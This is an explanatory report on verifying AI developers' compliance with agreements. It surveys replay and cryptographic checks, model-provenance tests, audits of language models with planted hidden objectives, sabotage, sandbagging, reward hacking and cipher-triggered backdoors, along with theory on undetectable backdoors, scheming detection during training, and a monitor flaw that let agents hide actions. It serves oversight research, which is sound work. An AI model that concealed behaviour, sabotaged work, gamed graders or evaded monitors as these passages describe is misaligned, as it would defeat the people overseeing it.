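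| Slightly more random sampling (temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0) | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The verifier could detect the last deviation within a few thousand tokens once it used the same hardware and software as the provider. An agreement should therefore require the provider to declare its equipment, or give the verifier a matching machine.

Replaying is cheap because a model reads a finished answer several times faster than it writes one. At the few dollars per million tokens that Karvonen and colleagues mention, checking 10,000 tokens costs a few cents. The provider doesn't have to do extra computing, but it must disclose its sampling method and seeds. Replaying could also supply the comparison rule for the secured chips on which Baker and colleagues want to repeat parts of a developer's declared work. Running the copy of the model inside an enclave would keep the weights from the inspector's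 staff.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, with random sampling turned off so that no seed was needed. Groq's answers were close to the original model's, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three companies' answers diverged further. People examined two of these companies, Cerebras and DeepInfra, and found an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. An AI inspector with access to the configuration files could plausibly find such innocent explanations in place of people.

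A provider could easily cheat in that trial by using the right model only when a customer turns random sampling off. To prevent this, an inspector would have to choose answers from ordinary traffic itself and replay them.

If 1% of answers come from another model, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. However, a test that wrongly flags 1% of the approved model's answers would also raise about three false alarms in that sample. The verifier would need a stricter threshold for flagging each answer, which should be feasible when the substitute is very different from the approved model and harder when the two are closely related. The sample must also come from a complete log. The check will still pass if the approved weights contain a deliberately hidden behaviour, because the verifier's copy will reproduce it.

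Karvonen and colleagues offer a more sensitive variant, in which the provider records a compressed summary of the model's internal activity as it answers. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights this way. However, a provider could write the answer by other means, then run the approved model over the finished text and record a perfect summary. The summary shows that the approved model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. Only the version that checks the choice of tokens would detect this, so an agreement that forbids certain models would need that version.

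### Proofs that need no second copy

Cryptography could let an inspector check a model's answer without running the model again. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a provider can produce a mathematical proof that it ran a given program on a given input, and that checking the proof usually takes far less work than rerunning the program. Some proofs also keep the weights secret. Such a proof gives the strongest assurance available about a single answer, because it covers every step of the calculation.

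The difficulty is the time required. Karvonen and colleagues report that, for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, a system called zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to the calculation and 803 seconds to prove it. An answer of 2,000 tokens takes about 2,000 passes, so the commitment would take roughly 23 days and the proof roughly 18.

In March 2026, Anchuri and colleagues presented a faster proof, which takes milliseconds to produce. The provider commits to the value of every unit in the network during the calculation. The verifier then picks a random unit in the last layer, and the provider reveals its value and the values that feed into it. The verifier recalculates the unit's value using the agreed weights and checks that it matches. It then repeats the check on one of the units that fed into that one, and continues back layer by layer until it reaches the question. If the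 provider used another model, some step on the path should fail.

Checking scattered units would not have worked as well. In the experiments, the values of different models tended to diverge only in the later layers, so a different model would often pass a check on an early unit. In tests on Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, checking the paths exposed models with very different behaviour, and several attempts to forge the values failed.

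This gives weaker assurance than a full proof. The method is meant to detect a substitute whose behaviour differs substantially, so on an ordinary question it may miss a copy with a little extra training in one restricted skill. The method also reveals some of the model's internal values, which a developer guarding its secrets would dislike.

Another approach keeps stronger proofs but uses them rarely. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) audits a small share of requests and reports that this reduces the number of requests the service can handle by less than 1%. The approach is suitable for catching a provider that substitutes models to save money, since the provider must cheat often to save much. It is less suitable when a single answer to the wrong customer would be a violation.

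Anchuri and colleagues also describe a procedure for settling disputes between two parties that both run the calculation. If their results differ, they compare their work at the halfway point, then at the halfway point of the half where the disagreement began, and so on. In a calculation with a billion steps, they need only about 30 comparisons to find the first disputed step, which a referee can check. The procedure relies on at least one party being honest, and each of two rival governments would have a motive to expose the other's errors. They would first need to eliminate rounding differences, or the search could end at a step where neither had cheated.

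### Where a model came from: the Pangu dispute

An agreement could also restrict a model and everything derived from it. The inspector would then have to recognise a derived model after its new owner had retrained and renamed it.

In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Both companies had published their models' weights. HonestAGI measured how widely the weights in certain parts of each layer were spread around their average, which gives a sequence of numbers from the first layer to the last. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' sequences and treated this as a fingerprint of common origin. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building Pangu by further training another company's model. It said the team had used some open-source code and followed the licences.

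Critics replied that models with no known connection could also score highly by this method. The objection is serious because any two sequences that rise steadily will correlate. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and their squares have a correlation of 0.98. If most models show a similar pattern from early to late layers, a correlation of 0.927 may be unremarkable. To interpret it, an inspector would need to know how often unrelated models of similar design score that high.

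Comparing individual units would provide better evidence. The order of the units within a layer doesn't affect a model's answers, so if two companies trained separately from random starting weights, the 17th unit in one model should be no more similar to the 17th in the other than to any other unit in that layer. An inspector could measure how well the units match in their actual order, then shuffle one model's units 999 times and measure again each time. Independently trained models would have a one in 1,000 chance of matching better in their actual order than in every shuffle. A copier could shuffle the units to hide the resemblance, so a robust test has to search for the best pairing first. The comparison would be harder still if the copier had changed the architecture, as Huawei would have had to do here, since Pangu Pro MoE divides its work among specialised parts and Qwen2.5-14B doesn't.

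Tests of behaviour can work across different architectures. Wang and colleagues found that models from the same family usually made similar tool choices. They also examined three Hermes models, which one developer made by giving three different base models the same extra training. Each remained closer to its own base than to the other two bases, so the extra training had not erased the signs of origin.

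But in the same experiment, the R1-Distill models, which also started from different bases, resembled one another regardless of base. DeepSeek had trained them on text written by its R1 model. Similar behaviour can therefore mean that one model contains another's weights or that both were trained on the same model's output. Such a test couldn't have settled whether Huawei copied Qwen, although it might be enough for a rule that covered both cases.

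Huawei could have provided better evidence from its own records. With early checkpoints, training data and a commitment made before training began, an inspector could repeat parts of the run and check whether Pangu started from random weights. Without that commitment, a developer accused after release would have to rely on records that it could have prepared later.

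## Finding undeclared training: audits of models with planted changes

Every large developer retrains its own models to fix faults or add skills, and an agreement would forbid only some of this retraining, such as extra training in hacking or virology. An inspector who returns after three months therefore has to find out whether the developer has changed the weights since the last visit and, if so, what the change does.

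An inspector can tell whether the weights have changed by comparing their hash with the one committed at the last visit, since altering even one number gives a different hash. But the inspector can't tell from the hash whether the developer improved the model's Portuguese or taught it pathogen protocols.

The most direct way to check a declared change is to repeat the training, as in the protocol of Choi and colleagues. This fails if the developer withholds the data, declares the wrong data or uses reinforcement learning. The inspector then has to work out from the model itself what the training did. Researchers have practised this on models that they or their colleagues had secretly altered.

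### Four teams and a concealed aim

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise from March 2025. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second AI model that imitates human judges in scoring the chatbot's answers. Anthropic invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents saying that reward models really make these errors, and then to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Anthropic also trained it never to admit this aim.

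Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. After an open-ended first phase, each team was given one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. Anthropic gave the teams different levels of access to the model and its data. The three teams that could search a representative sample of the training data found the answer. The fourth had no access to the data and did not find it.

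The successful teams found the small part of the data that described the reward models' errors. They could then read the errors listed there or question the model about such errors. On the fastest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often match to concepts. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours, noted which features became active, and looked for training passages that activated the same features.

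Anthropic later found that searching for documents with similar meaning found the same passages just as well. The autoencoder was more useful for explaining specific odd behavior. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, a search for similar documents returned only recipes, but the autoencoder's active features included some about reward models' errors. Turning those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

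Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, since there were only four teams and real training data may contain no short passage that explains everything. The sample was also representative because the people who had altered the model wanted a fair game. A developer trying to cheat an inspector would remove the telltale documents, leaving every team in much the same position as the one that failed.

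### Handing the investigation to AI agents

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI investigator agent solved the same puzzle in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, but it tended to fixate on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

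Finding a correct explanation and recognising it are separate tasks. If each run has a 13% chance of success and the runs are independent, at least one of ten will succeed with probability

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75.

But the inspector must pick the right explanation out of ten reports, most of which are wrong. Anthropic also developed its agent on the same puzzle it used for the final test, so even the 42% may be too high for an unfamiliar model.

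Two other agents had narrower jobs. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a person had specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything worrying, and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it collected. Checking compliance with an agreement that bans training in a named skill resembles the test-writing agent's job, because the inspector knows what to look for. The open-ended search matters for violations that nobody named in advance.

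A later trial still relied heavily on a human reviewer. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting files, and added two harmless versions. An auditing agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and one researcher had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, while the agent's own summaries and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs.

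The agent had usually described the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost the evidence when it combined the notes. Suppose 20 of 2,100 conversations score 9 out of 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2. The overall average is 2.07, close to a harmless model's 2. The researcher succeeded by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An automated inspector should therefore pass on its worst findings individually instead of averaging them.

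This was also an easy test, as the title indicates, because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide. Some openly wrote in their reasoning that they meant to sabotage the company.

### AuditBench: 56 altered models

A single puzzle can't show which methods work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models, each created with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every answer, while others appear only in certain circumstances. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally. A third, given an impossible programming problem, writes the expected test answers into its code and presents this as a solution.

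The number 56 comes from planting each behaviour in four models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours in two ways, using either example conversations that display the behaviour or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. The stricter method rewarded discreet answers and also penalised confessions. They reported in March that, before this training, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts and models trained on conversations to about 9%. The stricter method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

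The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. People designed the test but took no part in the individual investigations.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
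|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| A second AI model writes many text openings, and the suspect model continues them outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| A second AI model gets the suspect model to write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| A second AI model writes the first words of many of the suspect model's answers | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, but the agent must write the prompts itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
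| Results from Petri, an automated testing program with standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Changes to the suspect model's internal activity that push it towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's weights. They worked because they automatically sent the suspect model a wide variety of prompts. On its own, the agent rarely used the same techniques, and it never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools made the agent perform worse. When researchers pushed models towards honesty, the models often confessed to misconduct they didn't engage in, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads.

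The agent's success rate varied widely with how the behaviour was planted. Across all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and received the stricter training. On the latter models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over plain conversation. A developer with something to hide can choose its training method, so an inspector should plan for the lower figure.

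AuditBench also provides little evidence about false alarms. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and the agent gets ten guesses, most of which will usually be wrong even in a successful run. An inspector that sent a government ten accusations, one of them correct, would soon lose credibility. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the agent may also find real oddities that the original model already had.

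### Later scores on the same models

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make altered models describe their own training. They made about 600 copies of one model, gave each a known behaviour, and trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that led every copy to state what it had learned. They then attached the adapter to AuditBench models, which had not been used to train it. The investigating agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best of the older tools that analyse the model's internals. The current version of the AuditBench paper reports 58% for its own best tool, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

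The adapter's other results matter more for undeclared training. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that answered harmful requests if the user wrote them in a cipher. An inspector reading the training data might have missed this, because all of it was harmless or encrypted. A program that summarised the adapter's reports into five guesses identified the change in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The reports described the model's compliance with harmful requests but never mentioned a cipher.

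Shenoy and colleagues also tested a replica of the model from March 2025. With the adapter, the replica's reports covered 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with two without it, but never included the aim behind them. For the two sandbagging models from the UK exercise, 33% of the adapter's reports mentioned some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for models that weren't sandbagging. Such a difference might justify examining a model more closely, but it couldn't support an accusation.

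The highest detection rates come from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), which used an improved method of steering models towards honesty. With it, the agent found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours, compared with 42% to 44% without it. But the paper reports results only for models that had learned from documents, which AuditBench had shown to be easier to audit.

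### Comparing a model with its earlier self

None of the 13 sets of tools in AuditBench gave the agent the original model for comparison. An inspector who kept the checkpoint from the last visit, or could examine it inside an enclave, would have that advantage.

One comparison looks at internal activity. The inspector feeds the same neutral text *x* to both versions and records the activity at the same point in each, a long list of numbers that can be called *h*₀(*x*) before the training and *h*₁(*x*) after it. The average difference over many texts is

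*d* = average of [*h*₁(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)].

Averaging over many texts shrinks the differences that vary from text to text and keeps any shift common to all of them. If the differences vary by about 10 units between texts and the common shift is 1 unit, the shift can't be detected from a single text. Over 10,000 texts, the random part of the average shrinks to about 10/√10,000, or 0.1 units, a tenth of the shift. The inspector can then translate the shift into words, or add it to the model's activity and see what the model starts to write about.

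Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject leaves a shift of this kind that people and programs can interpret. An AI agent that examined the shift inferred the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. This is attractive for an inspector because the agent doesn't need to guess which question would trigger the hidden behaviour. But a developer might weaken the trace by mixing the forbidden material into a large amount of ordinary training data, so that the shift reflects many subjects.

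Comparison also works only if the earlier version had no hidden behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues tested this by training an adapter on a base model that already had one. For the two behaviours they tried, only 8% to 10% of reports revealed the behaviour, compared with 22% to 26% when it was added later. A developer that planted a restricted skill before the first inspection would therefore partly escape detection in every later comparison. For this reason, the first inspection should be the most thorough and ideally include evidence about the original training run.

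### Are planted changes easier to find than real ones?

All these success rates come from models that researchers altered on purpose, and several of the researchers suspect that this makes the hidden behaviour easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues say their models had narrow extra training, which changes a small and readable part of the internal activity. A tendency that developed gradually over a long training run might be spread more widely.

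This objection is serious for anyone who wants to know whether a model has developed bad aims by accident. It matters less to an inspector looking for forbidden training, because a developer who did such training would also have changed the model on purpose. The inspector's difficulty is that researchers usually plant one behaviour with a few thousand examples and little else, while a cheating developer could hide forbidden training within months of legitimate training.

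Anthropic also used its agents in the pre-release assessment of Claude 4, where they found several notable behaviours that nobody had planted. Nobody has a complete list of Claude 4's unusual behaviours, however, so it is impossible to calculate what share the agents missed.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested one method on planted and natural behaviours alike. The idea is that a model which already has a behaviour in some circumstances should need little training to show it everywhere. The procedure has four steps:

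1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour.
2. Train the model briefly on them, but let the training change only a small random share *p* of the adjustable weights.
3. Have an AI model score how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour, and divide this by the score after training with all the adjustable weights.
4. Do the same with a model, or a behaviour, that is above suspicion, and compare the two ratios.

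Kane and colleagues first built five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten standard ways of coaxing out a hidden behaviour failed to distinguish these from five honest models. They then trained 5% of each model's weights on examples of the behaviour, and all five altered models showed it more strongly than the honest ones did. The difference appears when roughly 3% to 25% of the weights are trained, because training too few teaches the model nothing and training too many teaches any model the behaviour. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from, even though the examples only resembled the planted behaviours.

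For a natural case, they used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code it never ran. Their own test prompts showed no sign of this before training. With *p* at 5%, the ratio was 0.64 for faking code runs. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier, large search for revealing prompts had failed to find. In a second natural case, Google's Gemma 3 needed a smaller share of weights to learn to express distress than two other companies' models did.

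These results suggest that such methods can detect more than laboratory artefacts. But other researchers had already discovered both natural behaviours, so Kane and colleagues knew what examples to prepare. They also chose AuditBench models that displayed their behaviours clearly, and say they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

An inspector enforcing a ban on a named skill would also know what examples to prepare, but it is less certain that the method works for skills. Kane and colleagues studied behavior that every model was capable of, whereas a model that hasn't been trained in a restricted skill may lack it entirely. The gap between a model secretly trained in the skill and one without it might therefore be wider, but nobody measured it in these experiments.

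### A limit that no better auditor can remove

Better tools may raise these success rates, but there is a mathematical limit to what an inspector can guarantee. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. For example, a classifier might sort loan applications into those to approve and those to reject. A backdoor in that classifier would let someone who knows the secret change the decision by slightly altering the application.

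One result is that a malicious developer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no inspector who can only send inputs and read outputs can tell the altered version from the original. The other is that, for certain training methods that rely on randomly chosen features, the developer can plant a backdoor that even an inspector with the weights, architecture and training data can't detect. The developer can do this while using the prescribed method and data, by tampering only with the random numbers.

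Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an inspector with a realistic amount of computing power to solve. Digital signatures and much of the internet's security rely on the same kind of assumption.

The theorem about full access doesn't cover the way companies train large language models, so it doesn't prove that an inspector with a chatbot's weights must fail. It also doesn't show how common such backdoors are, and most of the planted behaviours in the experiments above were much cruder. But it rules out a general method for certifying every model as free of backdoors. An inspector can report that it searched in specified ways and found nothing, but it can't know that a model is clean, so a treaty shouldn't require it to declare that.

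In the proof's full-access case, the developer cheats through its choice of random numbers. The developer also chooses a random number in the protocol of Choi and colleagues, where it helps set the starting weights. As a precaution, the other party could supply part of that number after the developer has committed to its data, so that the developer could not choose the outcome. This would prevent one way of planting a backdoor, but not others.

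Another option is to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites 2025 work by Goldwasser and others on this approach, which resembles using extra training against sandbagging. However, the developer would have to let the inspector change its product, and removing a backdoor would not show whether the developer had broken the agreement.

### Inspecting the training run as well as its result

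If the finished weights can conceal what happened, an inspector could look at the model while it is still in training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argues for this. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. It argues that a finished model could escape detection if it misbehaves only when nobody can catch it and people can't follow its reasoning. Signs of scheming might still appear partway through training, before later training teaches the model to hide them.

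Apollo proposes that outsiders gain access in three tiers.

| Tier | What the outsider examines | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluations | Copies of the model saved during training, including their written reasoning | A tendency that appears midway and later disappears from view |
| Data inspections | Example answers, training tasks, scoring programs, and the model's attempts at the tasks | Whether training rewarded the tendency, and which part of the data did so |
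| Process reviews | A log of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded | Whether the developer removed the cause of a problem or only its visible signs |

A developer that sees alarming reasoning might respond by training the model on more pleasant-looking reasoning. Each such step may be sensible, but after enough of them the developer has in effect trained the model to keep its reasoning presentable, and nobody can rely on that reasoning any longer. Process reviews address this danger, since the final weights don't show how often the developer did this.

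*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study with OpenAI, illustrates what checkpoints can reveal. It tested whether a model does what its developer wants or whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two usually coincide, so the researchers trained copies of the model on invented documents that changed its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They applied this method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an early checkpoint followed the grader's preference over the developer's 40% of the time, and a late one did so 87% of the time.

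The study shows that a model's tendencies can change greatly within one training run and that comparing checkpoints can measure the change. No result in the study confirms Apollo's main worry, that a tendency could be visible midway through training but hidden at the end. The tendency was strongest in the late checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint alone would have found it. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training.

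In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, an Apollo researcher reports that signs of test awareness rose from 2% at an early checkpoint of a training run to 20.6% at a late one. If a model gets better at recognising tests as training continues, results from early checkpoints are easier to trust.

Checkpoints would also help an inspector trace undeclared training. Suppose a developer has saved 100 checkpoints, and the last has a restricted skill that the first lacks. If the skill stays once it appears, the halving procedure that Anchuri and colleagues describe for disputed calculations would find the responsible segment after about seven tests. Apollo suggests a similar approach for a pilot project, in which the developer would share only the training data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

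Access is the main obstacle because it can expose a developer's secrets, and Apollo distinguishes two kinds. Training data is valuable only in bulk, so a developer can let outsiders analyse it on the developer's own machines and limit how much data leaves them. An algorithmic idea may fit into a few sentences, and a person who has read it can't forget it. Apollo proposes a confidentiality agreement for this case, which might satisfy two companies but would hardly satisfy two rival governments. An AI inspector whose memory both sides can erase would work better, if Shumailov and colleagues' conditions were met.

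In the version that needs the least access, the outsider sends a fixed set of tests or grading instructions, and the developer runs them and returns the results. Apollo thinks companies could start doing this immediately. It would work between parties who broadly trust each other, but a cheating developer could run the tests on a different checkpoint or edit the answers. Commitments to every checkpoint during training would let an inspector detect a later substitution, if the inspector eventually got to rerun some of the tests.

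Process reviews rely even more on the developer, because the developer writes the log. An AI model could compare the log with the checkpoints and the data, and flag any sudden change in behaviour that has no explanation in the log. An inspector would need to see other internal records and talk to the people who were there to find out why the developer made a decision, or whether someone left a warning out of the log.

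## Whether a developer followed its safety procedures: outside reviews inside AI companies

A developer keeps other records of its safety work besides a log of decisions made during training. An agreement could require many safety procedures, such as a risk review before release or limits on who can copy the weights. For each one, an inspector would have to check separately that the procedure exists, that the developer carried it out, and that it worked.

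Suppose a company bars employees from using a new model internally until it has passed a test for sabotage. An inspector would need separate records to verify that the model passed the test and that no employee used it before then.

| Claim | Records that would support it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure exists | The written rule, its date, and the name of the person responsible | Whether anyone follows it |
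| The developer carried it out | The test's raw output, the hash of the tested weights, and a log showing when employees first got access | Whether the test was any good |
| The procedure worked | Results of deliberate attempts to get a saboteur past the test, and reports of later incidents | Whether it would catch a kind of sabotage that nobody tried |

Software can check much of the second claim by comparing the hash of the tested weights with the hash in the access log, and then the dates. If the test finished on 3 March and an employee used the model on 2 March, the developer broke the rule. The list of models has to come from the system that gives employees access, because an untested model has no report in the safety team's files. An AI model could check whether each report covers what the rule requires. An interview is needed to find out whether the person who signed the report felt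 free to stop the release.

People can't examine everything this closely, so they have to sample. Suppose a developer released 40 models internally in a year and gave four of them only a sham review. An interviewer who looks into ten releases chosen at random will pick at least one of the four with probability

1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27)/(40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.70.

The interviewer would have to look into 21 releases to raise this above 95%.

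Even the first claim can be disputed, because developers rewrite their procedures. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which uses a series of AI Safety Levels to tie stronger safeguards to more capable models. In it, Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused it of breaking that promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that the current policy did set capability thresholds for level 4. Obsolete pointed out that the original had also promised "warning sign evaluations", which the new text lacked. The company's main list of versions didn't mention the dropped promise, though a marked-up copy on the same page discussed it.

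An inspector could have found that the developer complied with one version of the policy and breached the other. An agreement should therefore say which version binds the developer, and each party should keep a copy. AI models should be good at comparing two versions and listing every promise that was removed or weakened, since the inspector has both texts and can check each item on the list.

### What reviewers could check for themselves

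Until recently, outside testers mostly examined models rather than the companies' conduct. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers signed confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. Excerpts from its contracts treat even an unreleased model's outputs as confidential.

Some outsiders reviewed a method instead. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it estimated how dangerous someone could make them by fine-tuning, and asked outsiders to criticise the estimate. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. This kind of review helps show whether a procedure is good, but not necessarily whether staff follow it when a launch is late.

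METR has gone further with Anthropic's risk reports, the company's written assessments of the dangers its models pose. For a review in 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. It also drew on its own measurements of Claude models' time horizons. METR also reviewed the section on the risks of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. For that review, it saw five passages that the public version leaves out and a draft of the company's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

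These kinds of evidence deserve different weight. METR's own measurements don't depend on Anthropic's honesty, except that METR has to assume it tested the right model. An older internal document is fairly good evidence because employees wrote it for colleagues, though Anthropic chose which documents to share. A written answer is much weaker unless the reviewer can check it against other evidence. METR tries to mark the conclusions that rest on non-public evidence, so readers can see where they are taking its word. Readers would learn more if METR also marked which answers it had confirmed independently.

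METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test a safeguard, the system that monitors the company's AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor.

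An inspector who checked only documents would have correctly confirmed that OpenAI had a monitoring system and that it was running, but would have missed the gap. The exercise also shows how quickly verified findings can go out of date, leaving only the developer's own declaration. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. They had assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

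OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

### The contracts of late 2026

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and safeguards and assessing alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The announcement also says no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

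METR's terms with Anthropic are more specific. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR will publish its risk assessments. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

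CNA describes this as the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish on similar terms. The lowest tier is for narrow investigations, and its evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal activity). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the blog thezvi quote the terms at length.

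| Assessor | What it examines | Where the results go |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Two public reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a wider review of monitoring is still under negotiation | Public, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI runs on models after post-training | A public report, after redaction; the full version goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
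| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training runs | Mainly OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims, including that models have not attempted to subvert safeguards during internal use. Checking that claim means going through records of what the models did, which is close to what an inspector would do.

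Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks from early December 2026. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff may study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They may also study the models' written reasoning, many transcripts from past training and test runs, and documents arguing that the models are safe. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

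Two of its terms matter for an agreement. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which outsiders have no other way to examine. But it will publish every access request it made, whether OpenAI granted it, and how a refusal affected its conclusions. This is a modest substitute for completeness, since readers will at least know that the hidden material exists and that Transluce asked for it.

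Under an unusual rule, Apollo can't publish what it learned from employee interviews unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI selects which staff Apollo can speak with and can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

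OpenAI also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay is sensible when publication would help an attacker. But it would also let a developer repair a breach of an agreement before anyone else heard of it, so the inspector's report should keep the original finding and its date.

### Who checks the promises

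None of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers an evaluator's primary job. Going by the published scopes, this criticism is fair, since Apollo, METR and Goodfire study how models behave and Transluce studies OpenAI's tests. A developer could skip a promised review and still have a well-behaved model, so all four assessors might report good results even if the developer had breached an agreement requiring that review.

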